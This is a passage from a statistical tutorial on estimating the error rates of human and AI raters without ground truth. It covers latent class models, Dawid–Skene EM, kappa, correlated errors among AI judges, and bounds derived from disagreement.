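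Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. As a check, they looked at 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%.

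The match is encouraging, but the confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and they provide a check only on the estimates of missed cases. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the assumption is less plausible for two skin tests.

An operator could apply the design to easy and hard questions, or to an old and a new version of an AI. The assumption most likely to fail is that the raters' error rates are the same in both groups. Walter and Irwig give the example of screening women of different ages for breast cancer. Breast tissue changes with age, so the accuracy of mammography may change too. Similarly, an AI that makes fewer errors may make subtler ones, which users catch less often.

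### Three raters

With three raters, one group of cases is enough to estimate their error rates. The algebra is simplest when each rater is wrong as often on spam as on legitimate messages.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of messages, a person A on 10% and another person B on 20%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. For the AI and A, this happens on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of messages. The AI and B agree on 77%, and A and B on 74%. An analyst who sees only these three figures can recover the error rates, because for any two raters i and j

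2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

The left-hand side is 0.72 for the AI and A, 0.54 for the AI and B, and 0.48 for A and B. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the factors for A and B and leaves the square of the AI's factor:

0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

The AI's factor is therefore 0.9, so its error rate is (1 − 0.9)/2, or 5%. The same steps give 10% for A and 20% for B.

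If A were the only user and changed every label that looked wrong, the recorded error rate r would be 14%, nearly three times the true rate. About two-thirds of those changes would replace a correct AI label with a wrong one. The method works even though the AI is more accurate than either person. *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (Lehner, 2015) directly addresses this situation.

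With 1,000 messages, this estimate of e has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A rater who made no errors could match that precision by labeling about 380 messages, whereas A and B need 2,000 labels between them.

The formula can underestimate the error rate when raters err more often on one class of item than on another. Suppose 10% of messages are spam, and three raters each miss 40% of the spam and flag 1% of the legitimate messages, so each is wrong on 4.9% of all messages. Their mistakes are independent within each class, but most fall on spam, so they coincide more often than they would if they were spread evenly across all messages. Any two raters agree on 93.4% of messages, from which the formula gives an error rate of 3.4%.

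In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) found this mistake in a 2014 paper by Platanios and colleagues, which offered the formula as the solution for any classifiers (programs that assign labels) with independent errors. The formula is exact only if at least two of the three raters have symmetric errors. Otherwise the analyst has to solve all seven equations, using the frequency of every pattern of labels, not just the three agreement rates.

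Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues had solved the full system in 2020 and tested it on three standard datasets, which they chose because the classifiers' errors seemed likely to be nearly independent. On one dataset, the estimated accuracies of the three classifiers were within half a point of the true ones. On the other two, they were off by 4 to 13 points. The abstract describes the estimates as "better than one part in a hundred", which fits only the first dataset.

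Walter and Irwig estimated the error rates of three experienced readers who had checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 male asbestos mine and mill workers for a thickening of the membrane around the lungs. At least one reader reported it in 179 men, but all three reported it in only 34. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given miss rates of only 15%, 25% and 16%, because the majority is wrong whenever two readers miss the same case.

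If each X-ray were an AI's answer and thickening were an error, that 5.4% would be e. Its standard error was 2.3 points, even though the readers made 5,076 readings in total. One infallible reader would have needed only about 100 X-rays for the same precision. Walter and Irwig add that the data would also fit if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes.

### The Dawid–Skene model

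*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave the standard method for any number of raters and labels. Their model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each label the rater might choose. Each row shows how often the rater chooses each label when that category is the true one, so it adds up to 100%. For yes/no labels, the four entries are the rater's catch rate s, the false-alarm rate f, 1 − s and 1 − f.

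The model assumes that each case belongs to category k with probability πₖ, the base rate of that category. Given the case's category, each rater picks a label at random, independently of the other raters, with the probabilities in row k of that rater's matrix. The probability of the labels a case received is the product of πₖ and the matching entry from each rater's matrix, summed over all categories. The estimates are the base rates and matrices that make the whole set of labels most probable.

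If the true categories were known, filling in the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each category for each case. Since neither is known, the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two. It begins with a guess at the categories, usually from the raters' votes, and repeats two steps:

1. Treat the current probabilities as fractional cases and count up the base rates and each rater's matrix (the M-step).
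2. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each category for each case (the E-step).

Here is one round for ten messages, each labelled by the AI, A and B. The starting guess for each message is the share of these three raters who chose spam.

| AI | A | B | Messages | Starting probability of spam | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam | spam | spam | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| spam | spam | legitimate | 2 | 67% | 91% |
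| spam | legitimate | spam | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| legitimate | legitimate | spam | 1 | 33% | 7% |
| legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | 4 | 0% | 1% |

The starting probabilities add up to 4.33 spam messages and 5.67 legitimate ones, so the base rate of spam is 43%. The AI flagged the messages in the first three rows, which contain 4 of the 4.33 spam messages and 1 of the 5.67 legitimate ones. Its catch rate is therefore 92% and its false-alarm rate is 18%. The same calculation gives 77% and 12% for A, and 69% and 18% for B.

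The AI and A flagged the messages in the second row, and B did not. The probability that a message is spam and gets these labels is 0.433 × 0.923 × 0.769 × 0.308 = 0.0947. The probability that it is legitimate and gets them is 0.567 × 0.176 × 0.118 × 0.824 = 0.0097. The first figure is 91% of their sum, so the probability of spam for these messages rises from 67% to 91%. Messages in the third row also started at 67% but reach only 80%, because their second spam vote came from B, whose labels match the emerging consensus less well than A's.

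Further rounds push the probabilities towards 0% and 100%. The AI's estimated error rate falls from 13% after the first count to 5% after the second and 2% after the third, and continues towards zero. In the final estimates, all of the AI's labels are correct and every disagreement is an error by A or B.

Ten messages are too few to justify that conclusion. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, observe that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0% or 100%. Their software uses a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time and reports a range for each estimate.

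The equations have no valid solution for these ten messages, so solving them directly would have revealed a problem. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues count this as an advantage of the algebraic approach, because it can return an impossible answer when its assumptions don't fit the data, while a fitted model always returns its best fit. In a sample this small, though, chance alone could produce an impossible answer.

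#### How the model weighs votes

The category the model rates most probable can differ from the one most raters chose. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which 20% of cases belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two mediocre raters choose category 1 for a case, and a better rater chooses category 2. Under the model, the probability of category 1 is only 11%, partly because the better rater seldom misses category 1 and partly because category 1 is uncommon.

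*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) shows that for yes/no labels, the E-step amounts to a weighted vote. A rater's weight is the log-odds that they label a positive case correctly plus the log-odds that they label a negative case correctly. If positive and negative cases are equally common, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. A rater whose labels are unrelated to the truth gets no weight.

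Biased raters can still be useful. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to five dentists' readings of 3,689 dental X-rays. On 789 of the X-rays, only the fifth dentist reported decay. In the fitted model, the first four dentists rarely reported decay in a healthy tooth but often missed real decay, and the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth. The model gives some weight to each of the 789 reports, all of which a majority vote would have discarded.

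#### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who read forms describing 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, they estimated that this anaesthetist rated category 1 patients correctly 86% of the time and placed them in category 2 another 10% of the time. For all five raters, most of the inferred mistakes were off by one point.

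The refit gave 40 of the 45 patients a probability near 1 for a single category. Patient 3 was one of the other five, with a 60% probability of category 2 and 40% of category 1. These probabilities come only from the model, because nobody separately recorded the patients' actual health. Walter and Irwig warn that the estimates are probably very unstable, since there are 63 unknowns (12 error rates for each rater and three base rates) and only 315 ratings. The model also treats one anaesthetist's three ratings of each patient as independent, although someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way a few weeks later.

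### Swapped labels and local optima

Even unlimited data leave one ambiguity. In the three-rater example, the AI's factor was the square root of 0.81, which could be −0.9 as well as 0.9. The negative root gives error rates of 95% for the AI, 90% for A and 80% for B. These error rates produce the same agreement rates as the original solution, because raters who are nearly always wrong about a yes/no question agree as often as raters who are nearly always right. Swapping the names of the two true categories, and adjusting every error rate to match, always fits the data equally well. Statisticians call this label switching. With four categories, there are 24 equally well-fitting ways to assign the names.

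Choosing between the solutions takes outside knowledge. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the raters do better than chance (s > f). Hui and Walter need to assume this of only one rater, the established test. The base rate can also identify the right solution. If the condition is known to be rare, a solution in which 99% of cases have it must be wrong.

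These assumptions are usually safe, but they can fail when a popular belief is false. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model may assign low accuracy to the few who answer correctly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to panels of AI judges and picks the solution that agrees better with the panel's majority votes, so its estimates depend on the majority in the same way.

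EM can also stop at a local optimum, a set of estimates that no small change improves although a better set exists elsewhere. No round makes the observed labels less probable, so the algorithm can't pass through worse estimates to reach better ones. It can stall at the start too. If every message in the example began with a 50% probability of being spam, each rater's estimated catch rate would equal their estimated false-alarm rate, and the next step would return 50% for every message again.

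Raykar and colleagues start the procedure from the raters' votes and suggest repeating it from several other starting points. The analyst can then keep the estimates that make the data most probable. Comparing the runs exposes a poor local optimum but not swapped labels, because the swapped solution fits the data just as well.

### Extensions

Researchers have changed the Dawid–Skene model in several ways, mostly to relax an assumption or to use more information.

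**Difficulty.** The original model gives a rater the same chance of a mistake on every case in a category. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, lets that chance depend on the case. If a rater has ability a and a case has easiness b, the probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−ab)). A rater of ability 2 is right 95% of the time when b is 1.5 and 60% of the time when b is 0.2. A rater of ability 1 is right 82% and 55% of the time on the same cases, so easy cases are more useful than hard ones for telling the two raters apart. Difficulty also explains some of the mistakes that raters share. But GLAD has only one ability score per rater, so it can't distinguish a rater who misses spam from one who flags too much.

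*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) keeps separate catch and false-alarm rates and describes each case by its difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. *AGORA* (2026) uses a related model for AI judges that compare two answers instead of marking one right or wrong. It estimates how strongly each judge's choices depend on the difference in quality between the answers, and gives more weight to judges whose choices depend on it more.

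**Training a classifier at the same time.** Raykar and colleagues worked on detecting cancer in medical images, where the definitive test is a biopsy and most training labels come from radiologists who disagree. Their method replaces the single base rate with a classifier that predicts each case's category from its measured features. Each round of EM re-estimates the raters' error rates and retrains the classifier on the current probabilities. The features can help settle cases where the raters disagree, and the finished classifier can label new cases that nobody has rated. However, if the classifier resembles the AI under evaluation, its predictions may pull the inferred truth towards the AI's own mistakes, which could distort the estimate of e.

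**Estimates with guarantees.** Spectral methods avoid local optima by generalising the three-rater calculation. For two raters i and j, take the share of cases that both label positive and subtract the share expected if their labels were unrelated. The result is their covariance. If p is the base rate and their errors are conditionally independent, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (sᵢ − fᵢ) × (sⱼ − fⱼ)

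As with the agreement rates, each rater contributes one factor. The covariances of all the pairs form a matrix, and standard linear algebra can extract the factors from it without repeated guessing. Parisi and colleagues used this method in 2014 to rank raters by s − f. Jaffe and colleagues later estimated s and f separately, which also requires the base rate. They obtained it either from how labels coincide in groups of three raters or by trying a range of values and keeping the one that fits best.

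The estimates provably approach the true values as the number of cases grows, with errors that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The proof requires conditional independence and at least three raters whose labels are related to the truth. With more than two categories, the same approach recovers how often each rater is right about each category, but generally not which mistakes they make.

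**Sharing information between tasks.** Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, studied a system that sorted phrases into categories such as cities or fruit, among many other tasks. Several classifiers judged each phrase on different evidence. One might check whether a name ends in "burgh", and another whether it often follows the words "mayor of". The classifiers tended to have similar error rates on related tasks, so their model groups the tasks and pools their data. On two real datasets, its accuracy estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth. The model gives each classifier the same error rate on positive and negative cases, so it assumes symmetric errors, as the three-rater formula does.

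### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many studies that have several raters don't estimate error rates at all. They report how often the raters agree, or they report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall share of yes and no labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

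The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who reported whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, both on a questionnaire and to an interviewer. The two answers matched for 86 children, or 91.5%. Chance would produce about 57% agreement, so kappa is 0.80, which most researchers would call high. But a child who falsely denied smoking on the questionnaire probably did the same with the interviewer, and those two false answers count as agreement.

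Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose two reviewers mark an AI's answers right or wrong, and each is correct 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers, independently of the other. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, kappa is 0.64. If 5% are wrong, it is 0.25. The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, but chance agreement is much higher when nearly all the answers are right. A team that tracked kappa while its AI improved might wrongly conclude that its reviewers were getting careless.

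With only two raters, kappa can't reveal their error rates because there are too few equations to solve for them. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers for this reason. Passonneau and Carpenter add that two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree perfectly, even after the adjustment for chance.

Researchers still cite agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used three AI judges to mark answers from GPT-4o-mini. The judges agreed on 89.4% of answers on average, and the paper treats this as confirmation that its evaluation is reliable. When two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the judges' average error rate is at least 5.3%. The agreement figure sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because judges who make the same mistake agree. The paper calls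 the three judges independent, but two were versions of Llama 4 and the third was GPT-4o-mini, which was marking its own answers.

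## When raters and AI make the same mistakes

When two raters make the same mistake, agreement methods treat it as evidence that both are accurate. Raters can share mistakes because one has seen the other's answer or because the same cases mislead them both.

In the earlier spam example, the AI is wrong on 5% of messages, person A on 10% and person B on 20%. People often copy an AI's label even when it is wrong. Suppose A can now see the AI's label and copies it half the time. A and the AI agree on all of the copied labels and on 86% of the others, or 93% overall. The AI and B still agree on 77%. A and B agree on 77% of the messages where A copied and 74% of the rest, or 75.5% overall.

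Putting these three figures into the three-rater formula gives 0.86 × 0.54 / 0.51 = 0.911 for the square of the AI's factor. The factor is therefore 0.954, and the estimated error rate is 2.3%, less than half the true rate. If A copied every one of the AI's labels, the estimate would be zero.

The labels need not reveal that anything is wrong. Three independent raters with slightly different error rates would produce the same data:

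| | A copies half the time | Three independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 5% | 2.3% |
| A's error rate | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| B's error rate | 20% | 21.7% |
| All three agree | 72.75% | 72.75% |
| Only B differs | 20.25% | 20.25% |
| Only A differs | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| Only the AI differs | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| The AI and A are both wrong | 2.75% | 0.1% |

If half of the messages are spam, each of the eight patterns of labels is as common in one situation as in the other, so an analyst could not tell the two apart from the labels, however many there were. The situations differ only in the error rates and in how often the AI and A are both wrong, which nobody can observe without knowing the truth. B, the one independent check on the AI, looks worse than before. When B alone disagrees, B is right about one time in nine, but an analyst who assumed independence would estimate less than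 one time in 200.

A fourth rater can expose the problem. Suppose C judges alone and is wrong on 15% of messages. The formula estimates the AI's error rate at 5% from the AI, B and C, but at 2.3% from either trio that includes both the AI and A. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes this comparison as a test. In its experiments with four classifiers, the trios gave consistent estimates when errors were weakly correlated and inconsistent ones when errors were strongly correlated. A mismatch doesn't show which trio is right, though, and in this example two of the three estimates for the AI are wrong.

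The test also misses a blind spot that all the raters share. Suppose that 3% of messages mislead everyone, either because they are spam that looks legitimate or because they are legitimate but look like spam. If the AI misjudges how 2% of messages look, its true error rate is nearly 5%. The formula would give 2% for every trio, because it measures errors against how the messages look.

### The effective number of votes

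With trusted verdicts for a sample of cases, an analyst can measure how far raters share mistakes. Let φ be the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The average of k raters' verdicts is then about as noisy as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent verdicts. This is the effective number of votes. Five raters with a φ of 0.25 are worth 2.5 independent ones. However many raters join, the figure can't exceed 1/φ, which is 4 in this case.

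Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of independent votes for nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes.

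All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. With the same error rates but independent errors, they would all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single judge, compared with the 94% expected if errors were independent. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

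Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, they shared more errors, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference standard, since a wrong reference verdict makes every judge who answered correctly look wrong at once. Kohli also deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same verdict, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a fixed correct choice, they were worth 1.99 votes.

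Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

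The errors of a leading model and a small one had an average correlation of just 0.07. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number of votes measures independence, which judges that are often wrong can still add to a panel.

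Ignoring shared errors also makes results look more certain than they are. Ten judges comparing two systems on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 questions. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between the systems, while a test that counted each question once did not.

A low measured correlation does not prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot by taking pairs where judges biased towards the first or second position favoured one answer, then reversing the reference verdict so that this answer became wrong. With 20% of verdicts reversed, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but 21% of the decisions with strong majorities were now wrong. The correlation fell because the mistakes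 were concentrated in one group of judges.

### Do people share mistakes too?

All of these figures describe AI raters. Comparable figures for people are scarce, and they point in different directions.

Kohli estimated that ten people's votes would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the estimate comes from a simulation that drew ten labels per item at random from the 100 that people had given, and treated the people as interchangeable. The estimate also favours people because their majority verdict was the reference standard, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

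Vision researchers use error consistency to measure whether two raters fail on the same items more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The measure, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed for comparing people with image classifiers, is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer was right. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and AI models group visual elements, error consistency between two people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across pairs. If we treat 0.49 as a correlation, ten such people's votes would carry less information than two independent votes.

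The overlap between people's mistakes and the AI's matters most when estimating an AI's error rate from human corrections. The strongest models in *More Accurate, Less Human* had an error consistency of 0.54 to 0.59 with the human panel, about as high as that of the panel's most typical members. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in ordinary training data, error consistency between people and vision models was only 0.15 to 0.45.

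Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. The images showed the kind of evidence used in civil disputes, such as damaged parcels. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's. Even so, people could offer little help with the hardest fakes. On images from one of the best generators, the models caught 5.9% on average, and people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

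### Modelling the dependence

One remedy is to include shared mistakes in the statistical model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets. It gives each rater i a tendency hᵢ to vote yes, and each pair of raters a coupling Wᵢⱼ, which is positive if they tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. If Jᵢ is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

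exp( Σᵢ hᵢJᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ )

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The tendencies depend on the true answer, and the couplings may too. With every coupling at zero, the raters are conditionally independent.

Their example has three raters. The first and third usually vote alike, and the second usually votes differently from both. On one item, the first votes no and the other two vote yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a method that assumes the raters' errors are independent gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes. A method that accounts for how their votes are related gives 4%, because the second and third raters rarely vote yes together against the first, and they do so 25 times as often when the answer is no as when it is yes. Both calculations use the correct error rates for each rater, so the whole difference comes from the assumption of independence.

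Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested the model on the verdicts of six AI judges, without using the true answers to fit it. It recovered the right answer more often than a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent: 90% versus 82% for whether a passage was relevant to a question, 79% versus 72% for toxic comments, and 68% versus 61% for whether a summary was correct. This is a good sign, but it doesn't directly test the estimated error rates.

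The price is more unknowns. Every pair of raters adds a coupling, or two if the coupling depends on the true answer:

| Raters | Equations | Unknowns, no couplings | Unknowns, fixed couplings | Unknowns, couplings that depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

Three raters therefore give too few equations to estimate the full model, and even having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, had the same problem with medical and veterinary tests. When they added terms for dependence, the data no longer had enough information for a unique estimate, so they developed an algorithm that limits the number of unknowns.

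Analysts can also use what they know about the raters to reduce the number of unknowns. If only A can see the AI's labels, the model needs a coupling only between A and the AI. With four raters, the model then has 10 or 11 unknowns for 15 equations. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the ideal as deciding in advance which tests are dependent, based on knowledge of how they work. But Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often don't know whether the dependence exists, or whether it affects sick people, healthy people or both.

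### Asking the same judge ten times

An evaluator might ask one AI judge the same question several times and treat the replies as separate votes, instead of finding several raters. Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, under three prompts. The questions came from an easier and a harder set, giving 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. On the easier set, ten replies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

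If a judge accepts some answers ten times out of ten and rejects others ten times out of ten, a model that assumes independence gives a very low estimate of the judge's error rates, although the judge may be repeating its mistakes. In all 42 settings, the independence model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% interval for how often the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

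Zhang and Martinez replace it with a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of acceptance vary from answer to answer. The judge might accept one wrong answer 95% of the time and another only 10%. The model draws these probabilities from a beta distribution, which can be bell-shaped, flat or U-shaped, and a single extra parameter describes how similar replies to the same question are.

On the easier set, the new 95% intervals contained the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers in about 90% of settings. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 points for the independence model's intervals. On the harder set, they contained that rate in only 57% of settings. The beta-binomial model also needs at least five replies per question, because with four, two quite different sets of error rates can fit the data equally well.

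Adding more replies doesn't help if the judge accepts right answers no more often than wrong ones, meaning its catch rate s is no higher than its false-correction rate f. This happened in seven of the 42 settings, all with harder questions and a prompt that omitted the reference answer. The model assumes that s is higher than f, so it swapped the labels and tended to rate wrong answers as more likely to be right.

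Trusted labels can make the overall estimate much more accurate. In those seven settings, labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 27 percentage points to 4. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers to contain nearly the same share of right ones as the full sample. The labels did not make the verdicts on individual answers reliable.

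### What disagreement can rule out

An analyst who doesn't trust any model of dependence can list every combination of error rates that fits the data instead of making a single estimate. Suppose two raters answer 100 yes/no questions and disagree on 20. On each of those 20, exactly one of them is wrong, so they made at least 20 errors between them. At least one of them made 10 or more, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate, however their mistakes are related.

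The 80 questions on which the raters agree set no such limit, because both raters could be right on all 80, wrong on all 80 or anything in between. If they agreed on all 100 questions, their error rates would be equal, but that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The same reasoning applies to the example in which A copies the AI. A and the AI disagree on 7% of messages, so their error rates must add up to at least 7%. Both the true rates (5% and 7.5%) and the formula's mistaken ones (2.3% and 4.9%) meet this condition. Even if we assume that all three raters are right at least half the time, the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

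*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two labels and uses it to warn of inaccurate graders. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. GPT-4 chose the first answer four times and a tie three times, and the panel chose the second answer ten times. These counts are used to test whether both graders could be highly accurate on all three kinds of case.

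Suppose GPT-4 and the panel were each right on more than two-thirds of each kind of case. GPT-4 chose the first answer four times and a tie three times, so the first answer could be the right choice in at most five cases and a tie in at most four. The panel chose the second answer ten times, so that could be the right choice in at most 14. These limits add up to 23 cases, but there are 25, so at least one grader must have been right on two-thirds or less of at least one kind. The paper gives a stricter limit of 46%, which the counts don't support. If the right choice was the first answer in six cases, the second in 15 and a tie in four, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of every kind.

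A correctly calculated alarm never goes off without cause, since it relies only on counting. But *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that the alarm can't identify which rater is at fault. An answer key can be included as another rater, and if the alarm then goes off, the key itself may be wrong. The alarm doesn't go off when all the raters and the key make the same mistake.

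Mild assumptions about how raters' errors are related add little to what we can learn from counting disagreements. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, and proves an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. For a very large panel whose members agree on 80% of cases, the limit is the square root of 0.8, or 89.4%, compared with 90% from counting disagreements alone.

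## Simulations that test the estimators against a known truth

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true error rate but does not give it to the estimator. A program might simulate the user in the example of the thousand answers, where the true rate is 5%, and give the estimator only the user's corrections. Repeating this many times shows how far the estimates are from 5% on average and how much they vary.

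Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, distinguish simulations that show a method can work from those that try to break it. They also warn against confusing what the person running the simulation knows with what an estimator could use in practice. They reviewed 97 studies, published in a medical statistics journal, that generated data from a formula. In 69 of them, none of the simulation's settings came from real data.

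Two studies test estimates of error rates based on noisy human judgments. In one, several fallible experts rate every case. In the other, most answers get no verdict and the rest get only one.

### Experts who are less accurate than the system

Evaluators often treat a panel of experts as the truth if its members agree well enough, with a kappa of about 0.7 or more. Lehner objected that hard problems rarely produce that much agreement, and that the system may be better than the experts. The proposed alternative treats each rating as fallible evidence and works out the system's accuracy in four steps. Lehner illustrates them with ten cases, four experts and four categories, A to D:

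| Case | Experts' ratings | Most probable answer | Its probability | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C D C C | C | 86% | A |
| 2 | B D C C | C | 58% | C |
| 3 | C C D C | C | 86% | C |
| 4 | B B D D | B | 51% | B |
| 5 | A B B B | B | 83% | B |
| 6 | C B D A | A | 33% | A |
| 7 | A A A A | A | 97% | A |
| 8 | A D B C | A | 33% | C |
| 9 | D B A A | A | 66% | D |
| 10 | A D A B | A | 66% | B |

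The first step estimates the experts' accuracy from how often they agree. Four experts make six pairs per case, so there are 60 pairs in all, and 20 of them match (33%). If every expert is right with probability q, and spreads mistakes evenly over the other N − 1 categories, two experts agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² / (N − 1)

With four categories and 33% agreement, q is 50%.

The second step estimates how common each category is. The experts chose A in 27.5% of their ratings, but some of those were mistakes. An expert who is right half the time picks A for half of the true A cases and for one in six of the others. Using these rates as s and f in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated true share of 32.5%.

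Bayes' rule then combines the base rates with the ratings. In case 1, three experts chose C and one chose D. The probability of a true C with those ratings is 0.25 × 0.5³ × 0.167 = 0.0052, and the figures for A, B and D add up to 0.0008, so the probability of C is 86%. In case 6 the experts all disagree, so their ratings cancel out and the probabilities equal the base rates.

The last step compares the system with the most probable answers, allowing for the chance that those answers are wrong. Lehner groups the cases by the probability of the top answer. If that answer is right with probability g, and the system matches it in a share m of the cases, the system's accuracy is

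[(N − 1)m − (1 − g)] / (Ng − 1)

Cases 1, 3 and 5 form one group. Their average g is 85% and the system matches two of the three, which gives an accuracy of 77%. Averaging over all the groups gives 73.1%, or an error rate of about 27%. Kappa for the same ratings is only 0.11, so ordinary practice would have thrown them away. (The published table misprints one group's figures, but the average is correct.)

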